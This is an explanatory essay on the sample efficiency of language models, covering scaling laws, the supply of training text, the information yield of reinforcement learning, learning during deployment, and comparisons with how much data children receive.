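# Sample efficiency of learning algorithms, and whether AI systems could learn from far less data by learning during deployment

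## What sample efficiency means and what is being claimed

Sample efficiency, also called data efficiency, measures how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. It applies to any learner but has become a pressing concern for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Developers train the leading models on tens of trillions of words and word fragments, while a person encounters a few hundred million words by adulthood. Some researchers conclude that adding more text is an expensive way to make these systems more capable, that better learning algorithms could manage with far less, and that much of the learning could happen after release, while people are using the system.

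### How developers build and run a language model

A language model reads and predicts text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Its predictions depend on its weights (or parameters), the billions of numbers that training adjusts.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. The model works through a huge corpus and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as maximising the sum of $\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ over all positions $t$, where each term is the log-probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to a token given the tokens before it. Researchers track progress with the validation loss, which is the model's average error in predicting text it did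 not train on. An epoch is one full pass over the data. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of data.

After pre-training, a model continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions. Fine-tuning on example instructions and responses fixes much of that, and takes thousands to millions of labelled examples according to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026). Reinforcement learning usually comes last. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a second model that imitates human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it is a program that checks the answer, which works for a sum or a piece of code. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), a program is preferable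 where one exists because the noise in a learned grader's scores can dominate the training signal.

RLVR has grown quickly. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, wrote that it used computing power that laboratories had meant for pre-training, so models in 2025 were similar in size but had much longer reinforcement learning runs. Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, agrees that RLVR dominated the year but still calls pre-training the required foundation for everything else.

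After training, the weights usually stay fixed, so every user gets the same weights and conversations don't change them. The model can still adapt during a session through in-context learning, in which the instructions, documents and worked examples it reads affect its predictions.

### Putting a number on it

Suppose an established method needs 1 billion tokens to reach a certain validation loss, and a new method reaches the same loss with 200 million. The data-efficiency factor of the new method is 1 billion divided by 200 million, or 5.

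Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) give the formal version in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They train with the new method on $D$ tokens, use the baseline's fitted curve to estimate how many tokens $D'$ the baseline would need to reach the same loss, and report $D'/D$. At 200 million tokens, their best combination of techniques scores 5.17, close to the invented example, but that figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models. The best set of models they actually trained scores 3.75.

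The factor can mislead because a badly tuned baseline inflates it and because it leaves out computation. Kim and colleagues train several large models on many passes over the same text, which takes far more computing per token than ordinary practice. They also count only the real text, even when a model generates extra text for further training.

### Three quantities under one name

People use "sample efficiency" to describe how much data it takes to train a model from scratch, how much extra data it takes to add one skill to a trained model, or how much data a model needs within a single session. They often switch between these meanings when arguing about the subject.

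*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on the language model GPT-3, already distinguished sample efficiency in training from sample efficiency in use. It listed poor sample efficiency in pre-training among the model's limitations, but described GPT-3 as a step towards human-like efficiency at "test time", when the model gets one example of a task or none.

The amount of data needed to add a skill to a trained model gets less attention. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that it remains enormous. He writes that an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, whereas a trained model needs at least hundreds of human experts to write examples and grading guides for each new skill, and reinforcement learning may then run hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task. He points to job advertisements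 at the firms that supply such data, which are suggestive but not a measurement. Kim and colleagues measured one case, in which even the more efficient method used 4 billion tokens to add one subject, mathematics, to a trained model with 3 billion parameters. That method slightly beat the average score that the standard method reached with 73 billion tokens, a reduction in data that they put at a factor of 17.5.

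The quantities can differ widely when a model uses an unfamiliar programming library, a package of ready-made functions for other programs to call. In *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models code-completion tasks from four less common Python libraries, with and without the documentation in the prompt. The documentation averaged 140 to 310 tokens per function, depending on the library, and improved performance by 83 to 220 percent. Example code helped more than descriptions or lists of parameters. In the main test, however, the documentation included the example from which the researchers had built the task, so part of the gain may be copying.

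Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, set a harder test. Their tasks for numba-cuda, a library first released in 2024, require nearly seven of its functions on average. With the exact specifications of those functions in the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model LLaMA3.1-70B solved 44.22 percent of tasks at the first attempt, up from 35.88 percent. Across the models in the study, many of the failures they examined came from misusing functions that were described in the prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned smaller models on examples the models had generated themselves, 6,000 for numba-cuda and 20,000 for a second library, and pass rates rose by 13.53 to 31.66 percentage points.

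The same system can be very inefficient to train and still pick something up quickly in use. Llama 3 70B, the predecessor of the larger model in that test, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a figure Patel uses in a second essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Training a library into the weights took thousands of examples. Within a session, the specifications of about seven functions were enough for a modest but real improvement. At the lengths Chen and colleagues report, that would be one or two thousand tokens. The comparison is rough, since the fine-tuned models were different ones and gained more. All these models are also old, so their success rates are a poor guide to current systems. But the gap in the amount of data is too large for either point to matter much.

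This quickness depends on pre-training. A model can use a 200-token description of a function, for example, because it has already read a vast amount of code. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks in the session or only recognised tasks it had met in training. It suggested that the answer varies by task: translation must come from training, while using a freshly invented word looks more like new learning. In-session efficiency is impressive if pre-training is treated as part of what the learner starts with, but overall efficiency is very poor if pre-training counts as practice.

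### Chollet's definition of intelligence

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the researcher François Chollet, defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, after allowing for what it started with (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience) and how far the test departs from the practice (generalization difficulty). Generalization difficulty is the amount of extra code needed to turn the shortest program that performs perfectly on the practice situations into one that is good enough for the test, divided by the length of the resulting program. A value of zero means the practice solution is already good enough for the test.

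The allowances matter because, with unlimited training data or enough built-in knowledge, a system can do well at any task its developer knows in advance and still be unable to adapt to a new one. Chollet also separates the learning system from the "skill program" it produces. On his account, a training algorithm is the learning system, and the trained network with its frozen weights is the skill program, though a skill program may have a working memory. A language model's test scores would then describe the skill program. In-context learning complicates this division, since the model keeps learning while its weights are frozen.

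Chollet did not present this as the only correct definition of intelligence, and others have argued against treating it as one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is a manifestation of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with being hard to satisfy by adding training data, but warns that ARC-AGI, the set of abstract puzzles that puts the definition into practice, may measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle. The claim about training data concerns cost and feasibility, so it doesn't depend on a definition of intelligence.

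### The claim, step by step

Stated in full, the claim has three steps:

1. Adding training tokens is a costly or limited route to more capability.
2. Better learning algorithms could reach the same capability with far fewer tokens.
3. Learning in deployment could replace part of pre-training.

Albert Gu, who teaches machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University and is chief scientist of Cartesia AI, states the first two in *More learning, less data*. He writes that scaling up models and data may be reaching diminishing returns and that new sources of data are running out. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the stock of web text grows by 3 percent a year while the computing power used for pre-training grows fourfold.

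A model that learns inefficiently can still be profitable, however. Patel, who thinks the inefficiency is real and severe, also gives the best reason for a laboratory not to care: it pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. A model can therefore be very profitable even if it had to read every public code repository to become a competent programmer, a requirement that would make a person unemployable. The argument works for common tasks, which developers can cover in training, but is weaker for work that keeps producing unfamiliar problems.

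Gu argues that since people learn from orders of magnitude less data than AI systems, some algorithm, objective or architecture must be able to do the same. This is a good argument that such efficiency is possible, provided that the estimate of human data leaves out nothing important. Critics say it leaves out evolution and everything people take in besides words. The argument also doesn't explain how to build such a system or estimate how much compute it would take to run.

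In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues for learning during deployment because only use reveals how a particular organisation works and what mistakes a model tends to make there. He imagines that by the end of 2027 such experience could be the main source of improvement. One workplace produces little data, so this scenario depends heavily on better sample efficiency. Without it, a developer can still pool data from many users and teach a model what they have in common, but not what is specific to each. Models would still need pre-training, because an agent has to be competent before anyone will give it real work, but they would learn later, more specialised skills during deployment.

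### Where the new learning would be stored

Deployment-time adaptation covers any learning after release, and it can be stored in the context, in notes or in the weights.

Context is immediate and detailed, but the model loses it when the session ends. It also takes up a lot of memory. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B uses 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token it reads in a session, against 0.075 bits of weight storage for each token of its training data, a ratio of about 35 million. He also describes the opposing view that context may be enough: if an employee needs six months to become useful, perhaps a context window can grow to hold six months of experience.

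Notes are text that a model writes to files and reads again in a later session, and they don't change its weights. Patel doubts that notes can pass on skills, and compares the process to teaching the saxophone by having each beginner leave written advice for the next. The comparison fits skills like playing an instrument, but it less obviously fits facts such as where a company keeps its invoices.

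Changes to the weights last and take up no room in the context. Continual learning, in the strict sense, means repeatedly updating the weights from a stream of new experience without losing earlier abilities. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of those abilities. Another is that ordinary weight updates need many examples, while a session supplies few. One proposed remedy builds on distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the predictions of another (the teacher). In on-policy self-distillation, the same model is both student and teacher. As the student, it does not see the session's context, and it is trained to match, on its own outputs, the predictions it makes as the teacher with that context. A more speculative remedy is a world model, a learned simulator of the consequences of actions, in which a system could practise far more often than it could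 in reality.

### Which evidence bears on which step

Scaling laws and training budgets bear on whether training on more tokens yields too little to be worthwhile, since they show how much an additional trillion improves a model. Comparisons with people help answer whether a much better algorithm is possible, but don't show what it would be. Pre-training experiments with a fixed amount of text are more direct evidence on whether one is possible, because they yield a working method and a measure of how much less data it needs, though usually at a small scale. Experiments that use a little real data to generate more practice matter both for better algorithms and for deployment, where real data is scarce. Tests of learning within a session, and of writing new experience into the weights, show what is technically feasible after release. Deployed products show what companies have found worth the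 cost and the risk. Forecasts give informed guesses about dates but no evidence that any method works.

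## What scaling laws and costs say about buying capability with tokens

A scaling law lets a developer estimate how much a model will improve with more training text. The best known comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Researchers call the result the Chinchilla law, after the 70-billion-parameter model the team then trained to test it.

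### The Chinchilla law

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. Researchers estimate $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the results of training runs.

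Hoffmann and colleagues published $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, but these estimates were flawed because their fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents made the fit worse. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) discovered this in *Chinchilla Scaling* after reconstructing 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper. The published constants implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the original team's two other methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The re-fit also gives about 20, with $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $\alpha = 0.3478$, $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also concluded that the original guidance was robust.

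Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The re-fitted law predicts a loss of 1.974 for such a model, the sum of a constant 1.817, a size term of 0.082 and a data term of 0.075. Ten times as many tokens would shrink the data term to 0.032 and reduce the total loss by about 2 percent. Even unlimited text would not bring the loss of a model this size below 1.899. To halve both the size and data terms, a developer would need about 7.3 times the parameters and 6.7 times the tokens. Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so the computing bill would be 49 times as large.

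Small differences in loss can matter a great deal, so these returns may not be as terrible as they look. Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, used about the same computing power as Chinchilla. The re-fitted law predicts that their losses differ by less than 0.03, yet Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, more than 7 points above Gopher. The law shows that each further reduction in loss costs much more than the last, but not whether the reduction is worth the money.

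### What unlimited parameters would save

Larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss, but in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that building bigger models would not be enough to close the gap with people. He guesses that a frontier model has about 5 trillion parameters, one or two orders of magnitude fewer than the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, but says that even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data requirement only about tenfold.

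The calculation starts from a model whose developer has divided a fixed computing budget in the best way between parameters and tokens. A 1 percent increase in either costs the same, so at the best division each must reduce the loss by the same amount. That gives

$$\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

and the loss above $E$ is therefore $(1 + \beta/\alpha)$ times the data term. If the number of parameters goes to infinity, the size term vanishes. The data term can then grow by a factor of $(1 + \beta/\alpha)$ before the loss is back where it was, and the smaller number of tokens $D'$ that produces this satisfies

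$$\frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The saving is a factor of 8.5 with the published exponents and 7.1 with those of Besiroglu and colleagues. An infinitely large version of Chinchilla would still need about 190 billion tokens.

How far can one trust a formula at infinity? Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, a study from Meta, found that the Chinchilla law makes its largest errors where a model is very big for its data or very small for it. The law adds the size term to the data term, as if the benefit of extra parameters did not depend on how much text the model reads. In their measurements it does depend on that. Their alternative raises the sum of the two terms to a power $k$ before adding $E$:

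$$L(N,D) = \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k} + E$$

Equal loss still requires an equal sum inside the brackets, so $k$ drops out and the formula for the saving keeps its form, but the exponents change. On a public collection of 404 training runs, the saving is about 14 with the Chinchilla law and 7.7 with the new one. On Meta's own 134 runs, it falls from about 8 to 2.7. So the better-fitting law, if anything, strengthens Patel's case.

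His figure assumes that the starting model was compute-optimal, and many are not. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss only for a fixed training budget, and that developers go far beyond it to get a small model that is cheap to run. Llama 3 70B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, over 200 per parameter. Unlimited parameters would reduce its data requirement by a factor of 15 with the original constants (unrounded) and 33 with the re-fitted ones, but much of that saving comes from reversing the developer's choice of a small model.

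The law also assumes that the model sees each token once. Repeating text can help, and stronger safeguards against memorising it can change the law's constants. With such safeguards, Kim and colleagues found a parameter exponent of 1.02 instead of 0.34. The calculation applies to one way of training and doesn't limit how much data another way could save. Patel believes that people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than these models. If he is even roughly right, bigger models trained in the usual way won't match people's sample efficiency.

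### The supply of text

Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with four times the compute should use about twice as many tokens. Web text is growing too slowly for that. At the rates that Kim and colleagues cite, compute grows fourfold a year, so after five years developers would have about 1,000 times the compute and need 32 times the tokens, while the web would hold 16 percent more. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard run by the research institute Epoch AI, puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models even higher, at fivefold a year.

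The shortage has been slow to arrive because the web is so large. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) estimates that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, holds 130 trillion tokens, the pages in Google's index 510 trillion, and all the text online 3,100 trillion. The 95 percent interval for the indexed pages is wide, from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Growth is also uncertain. The text on an average page grows by 2 to 4 percent a year, but the number of pages in Google's index seems to have barely changed in a decade, and the paper uses a range of 0 to 10 percent.

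From experiments with filtering, Villalobos and colleagues (2024) judge that developers can use between 10 and 40 percent of deduplicated web text for training. Training on the usable text several times might be worth as much as having three to five times more of it. After both adjustments, they estimate an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, for which Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

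The largest training sets at the time held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion in about four years. The study's median date for full use of the stock is 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Epoch AI also gives a higher growth rate for language data sets, 3.7-fold a year, at which they would reach 300 trillion in about two and a half years.

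Tatsunori Hashimoto, who worked with Kim on the study of data-limited pre-training, says in his slides *Back to the future* that data limits have not been acute so far because the internet is so vast. Forethought's more recent *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) says that limited data already somewhat reduces the gains from larger pre-training runs. Both can be true if the best text has begun to run short first. Neither claim implies that progress will stop suddenly, and Villalobos and colleagues expect generated text, transfer from other kinds of data and better data efficiency to support further progress. Private text, which their total leaves out, might also help.

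### Paying for expertise

Web pages mostly contain finished work, such as a completed spreadsheet, and rarely show how the expert produced it. Forethought calls this a problem of coverage rather than quantity or quality. More text of the same kind doesn't fix it, so developers pay people to create what is missing. OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Scale AI, a data supplier, has moved from casual online workers to credentialed specialists. The start-up Mechanize turns real software into reinforcement learning environments, simulated settings where a model can attempt a task and a program can check the result.

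The total cost is uncertain. Patel writes that the industry earns billions of dollars a year and will soon earn tens of billions, but he gives no source for either figure. Total revenue would also be a poor measure of sample efficiency, because it grows when developers want more skills as well as when each skill takes a lot of data. The fact that the expense recurs is more informative. Forethought thinks automating AI research may require recordings of researchers' screens, or environments for most parts of their work, because training on some tasks still seems to transfer rather weakly to others.

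### How little a pass or fail reveals

The philosopher Toby Ord quantifies another drawback of reinforcement learning in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He compares how much information a model receives per token it processes or generates in each kind of training.

Pre-training gives the model the correct next token at every step. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from each token at the start. Later it can predict much of the text from context, and Ord estimates that each token then provides about 3 bits. As a check, he divides the storage in GPT-4's weights, roughly $3 \times 10^{13}$ bits, by its roughly $10^{13}$ training tokens, which also gives 3 bits per token. He calls the close match surprising, but the figures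 are approximate and OpenAI has not published the model's details.

In RLVR, the model may write thousands of tokens before the checking program returns a pass or a fail. That result carries at most 1 bit of information, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 90 percent, it carries about half a bit. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, used 12,000 to 23,000 tokens on a competition mathematics problem, so Ord takes 10,000 tokens as a typical attempt, which gives 0.0001 bits per token. For long programming tasks he guesses a million tokens, which gives 0.000001 bits per token. Pre-training provides 3 bits per token, which is 30,000 times the figure for mathematics problems and 3 million times the figure for long programming tasks.

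Ord calls these figures ceilings. A model may not absorb all the information in its training, and partial credit can convey more than a pass or fail. Some bits also matter more than others. Whether a proof works, for example, is more useful to know than the exact wording of a hasty internet comment. This helps explain how RLVR could produce such large gains in mathematics and programming. Ord himself attributes the gains to RLVR teaching narrow skills in great depth, while pre-training teaches a little about almost everything.

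However, this calculation mainly covers computing power. In RLVR, the model generates the tokens itself, so the developer buys tasks rather than tokens and can reuse each task many times. But once the model reliably solves a task, the result is predictable and the model learns almost nothing from further attempts. The developer then needs new tasks of the right difficulty, and longer tasks make each attempt more expensive.

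### Paying once, and what nobody can replay

The usual defence of these costs is that a single training run serves billions of sessions. Under the Chinchilla scaling law with re-fitted constants, a model half the size of Chinchilla could match its loss by training on 3.6 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Training would take about 30 percent more computing, but each later use would take about half as much. As long as tokens are cheap, the developer of a popular model therefore has good commercial reasons to train a smaller model on more data, even though this makes the model much less sample-efficient.

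In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes how laboratories train models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments, hoping to produce a general ability to solve problems. On this view, it doesn't matter how much data training takes as long as the finished model learns quickly within a session.

Patel responds that developers can't buy some kinds of experience, however much they spend. He points out that models have been slow to learn to use ordinary websites and office software, although a program can easily check whether an order went through. He thinks this is because developers also need to run the same task many times in parallel from the same starting point. They can copy a code repository a thousand times, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents making the same purchase. Developers can build imitations of such sites,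 which currently takes a lot of labour, but Patel expects it to take less as models become better programmers.

Nobody can build a simulation of a court case, an election campaign or a new business that is accurate enough to practise on. The result may take months or years to arrive, and it is hard to tell which decision made the difference because nobody can rerun events with only one decision changed. Patel concludes that a system can learn such work only if it learns a lot from a small amount of real experience. Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman, who similarly argues that a model that works for a month and then gets a single pass or fail will improve very slowly.

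This is a convincing case that developers can't train models for these jobs the way they train them for programming, but a less convincing one that the data doesn't exist. Courts hear many cases, and a company whose model assisted with thousands of them would see how they turned out. But the model couldn't attempt the same case repeatedly, so it would have to learn from cases that differ in many ways at once, and better sample efficiency would help it do that.

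The disagreement is about how well skills transfer between tasks. If practice on checkable tasks makes a model good at running a campaign, the laboratories don't need campaigns to practise on. Patel thinks this is an open question. His evidence against strong transfer is a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that models trained on short contexts may get worse on long ones, and Patel admits that he may be reading too much into it. Ord points to DeepMind's game-playing systems, where training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Those systems had no broad pre-training, so they are weak evidence about language models.

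### Whether sample efficiency has improved

Training a model to a given level of capability now takes much less computing power than it used to, a trend researchers call algorithmic progress. This is not evidence that models now learn more from each token, because a method can reduce the computing power needed while using more data.

Under the re-fitted Chinchilla scaling law, a compute-optimal model would need about 47 billion parameters and 890 billion tokens to match Gopher's predicted loss. It would use half of Gopher's training compute but three times its data. By the usual measure, the switch to compute-optimal training was therefore twofold algorithmic progress, even though it made sample efficiency three times worse. Other advances, such as designs that activate only part of the network for each token, can reduce the computation per token without changing how much text the model needs.

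Removing spam and duplicates from a corpus may also let a developer's next model reach the same score with fewer tokens and less computing, even though the learning algorithm is the same. Forethought thinks it quite plausible that a large fraction of measured algorithmic progress is really improvement in data. This is a judgement, and Forethought's essay does not estimate the fraction. The point is still notable because it counts against the essay's own forecast that data shortages will not prevent an explosive acceleration of AI research.

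Patel goes further and doubts that sample efficiency in training has improved much in recent years. He believes that developers have mostly widened and improved the data. His main evidence is that openly released models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to Epoch AI. He argues that competitors can copy data by collecting a leading model's answers but can't copy training tricks that way, so a short lag suggests that data matters most. This inference is shaky because training tricks also spread through published papers and staff who change employers, so the lag could be short either way.

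To separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the data, researchers would have to measure the data-efficiency factor of new methods relative to old ones on the same text, with both tuned equally well.

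## What comparisons with human learners show

People seem to have a much better learning algorithm than current AI systems do, which is the best reason to think that one is possible. They become fluent speakers and learn skilled jobs after hearing and reading a tiny fraction of the number of words in a frontier model's training set. Researchers disagree about the size of that fraction, and even more about whether words are the right thing to count.

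### Counting the words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to about 210 million words over 18 years, which he rounds to 200 million tokens. He puts the training sets of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A set of 20 trillion tokens would be 100,000 times as large as the person's total, and a set of 200 trillion would be a million times as large.

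Estimates of how many words children hear are based on recordings. A 2017 study by Gilkerson and colleagues put the speech around a child at 2 to 7 million words a year. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly as many words as a child hears, uses this estimate. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) gives the resulting total as 24 to 84 million words by age 12, which the organisers round up to 100 million. The total includes overheard speech. Children hear fewer words addressed to them, and that number can vary tenfold or more between cultures and social groups.

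Such recordings come from a small device that the child wears in a vest pocket for a day, and software estimates how many words adults speak nearby. The software leaves out television, and its counts correlated at 0.73 with human annotations in one Mandarin validation, according to *The home language environment and early language ability in rural Southwestern China*. *Home-literacy environments and language development in toddlers with Down syndrome* notes that the norms cover only children aged 2 to 48 months. Two thirds of the 12-year total is therefore extrapolation, and the total leaves out reading. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) extrapolates from the same study and estimates 100 million to 1 billion words by age 13.

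The gap remains very large even if estimates for children differ tenfold. *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), a post by Samuel Knoche on the forum LessWrong, lists openly released models with training sets of up to 40 trillion tokens. That is about 30,000 times the highest of these estimates for children and over a million times the lowest.

These ratios don't measure data efficiency, though, because the two learners end up with different abilities. A frontier model is trained on text about law, medicine and programming in dozens of languages, and some of its trillions of training tokens give it a breadth of knowledge that no person has. Nobody knows how many tokens it would take to train a model to have only one person's knowledge.

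### Giving a model what a child hears

Training a model on speech that real children heard makes the comparison fairer. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) used 2.8 million tokens of transcripts from videos recorded from the point of view of young children in 20 English-speaking families. After training on all the transcripts, a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model, picked the grammatical sentence from a pair 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On two-choice tests of word meaning and everyday knowledge, it scored 50.5 and 50.1 percent, barely better than guessing.

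This test is harsh because the transcripts hold about 2.1 million words, roughly one year of speech at the bottom of the BabyLM range, and the model had no images of what the families were talking about. Still, the results suggest that grammar is much easier than meaning to learn from a small amount of speech alone.

Michael Frank, the psychologist on that team, has since studied how quickly the benefit of experience grows. In *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), he analysed repeated vocabulary checklists that parents filled in for 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, in English, Norwegian and Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child of age $t$ says a given word grow in proportion to $t^{\kappa}$. If every exposure to a word counted equally, $\kappa$ would be 1 and the odds would double when the child's age doubled. His estimates of $\kappa$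 ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the data sets, and at 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,550.

Frank then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children. The models' equivalent of $\kappa$ stayed around 1, both over one model's training and across separate models trained on more and more data, so their learning did not speed up as children's does. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" a day after a trip to the zoo.

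Part of the children's acceleration may have little to do with learning from text, because their memory and processing speed mature, and parents' reports of what a child says also reflect how well the child can pronounce words. Frank also suggests that children may learn how to learn, using the language they already know to make sense of new sentences. Large language models do something similar within a session, but Frank notes that this ability typically emerges only after vastly more data than a child receives. The tests used small models of an old design, so they don't rule out a similar acceleration in other networks.

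### Evolution as pre-training

Humans are born with some innate mental structure. Hundreds of millions of years of evolution may be comparable to pre-training, and a lifetime of learning only to fine-tuning.

The size of the genome limits how literally one can take this. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possible letters, which takes 2 bits to record, so the total is 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. *AI Learning Efficiency* puts it at about 700 megabytes. Patel gives 3 gigabytes, which is the size of the sequence at one byte per letter. The correct figure is a quarter of that, which strengthens his argument. Frontier models occupy terabytes. The genome also has to specify the rest of the body, but even if all of it specified the brain's connections, it would have only one bit for every 25,000 of them.

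So the genome can't contain anything like a trained model's weights. But it could contain a very good learning algorithm, a useful initial layout and a set of innate drives, which might all fit in a small space. Patel thinks evolution found the equivalent of a model's training settings and its loss function, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. Knoche points to curiosity as an example. Game-playing systems that earned a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations were the first to beat a standard human benchmark on all 57 games in an Atari collection.

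The genome argument therefore rules out inherited knowledge on the scale of a language model, but not an inherited advantage. It also doesn't account for how much search it took to find that advantage. Evolution searched for hundreds of millions of years, with each ancestor's life as one trial, and Knoche expects developers to need some effort to rediscover the more specialised drives.

### Sight, sound and touch

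The word count leaves out everything else that a child sees, hears and feels. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in 2024 that a four-year-old has received far more data through the eyes than a language model gets from text. He multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second and 16,000 waking hours, which gives 1.15 petabytes. A training set of 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each is 20 terabytes, so the child has received 57 times as much data. Extending his assumptions to age 12 raises the factor to about 170.

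Knoche revised the estimate using measurements on guinea-pig retinas, which suggest that an optic nerve fibre carries about 10 bits a second, not 80. He also counts the second eye as adding 20 percent, because the two eyes see nearly the same scene. Training sets have also grown since the original estimate.

| | LeCun's assumptions, to age 12 | Knoche's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Information per fibre | 80 bits a second | 10 bits a second |
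| Two eyes relative to one | 2 | 1.2 |
| Total visual input | about 3,450 terabytes | about 300 terabytes |
| Text training set | 10 trillion tokens | 40 trillion tokens |
| Size of the text | 20 terabytes (2 bytes a token) | 20 terabytes (4 bits of information a token) |
| Visual input relative to text | about 170 times | about 15 times |

The correction removes more than nine tenths of the child's advantage in LeCun's estimate but still leaves the child ahead. Even 15 is probably too high, because the text figure accounts for how predictable text is, while the visual figure doesn't account for repetition over longer periods, such as seeing the same bedroom every morning. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), a speculative essay on why brains and artificial networks differ, calls the raw bit rate meaningless for this reason and notes that image models represent a whole picture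 with a few hundred or thousand tokens. Patel puts all the sensory input of a childhood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, far below a frontier training set. These estimates differ mainly because there is no agreed way to convert experience into tokens.

Blind people offer a better test than any of this arithmetic. People born blind don't have the severe disadvantage we would expect if visual data were what made people intelligent. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, commenting on Knoche's post, says that blind and deafblind people are basically as smart and competent as anyone else, except where the missing sense is directly relevant. He believes vision supplies over 99 percent of the brain's sensory data, but says he hadn't checked the figure and that the calculation is controversial. Knoche guesses that the other senses together carry about as much data as vision. A blind child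 would therefore receive less than a hundredth of the usual data by Byrnes's estimate but about half by Knoche's, which would make the argument much weaker. Deafblind people are stronger evidence on either estimate because they also lack hearing.

Patel adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. This claim is less certain than the point about vision, because he gives no figure and signed conversation also counts as language input.

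The quality of experience may matter more than the quantity. A child can handle objects, ask questions and look again at whatever was confusing. In theory, a learner that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. However, *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* observes that real children often choose badly, for example by watching the same video hundreds of times.

### The size of the brain

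Larger models need less data to reach a given loss, and the brain is very large. Knoche uses an estimate of 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If one synapse corresponds to one parameter, the brain is about 15 times the size of Claude Mythos, a frontier model rumoured to have 10 trillion parameters.

According to the re-fitted Chinchilla law, making a compute-optimal model 15 times larger would cut the tokens needed to reach the same loss by a factor of about 3.9. Even unlimited size would cut them only about tenfold, by Patel's estimate. Both savings are small compared with a gap of 30,000-fold or more. Size could explain much more of the gap only if brains follow a different scaling law, as Patel also concludes.

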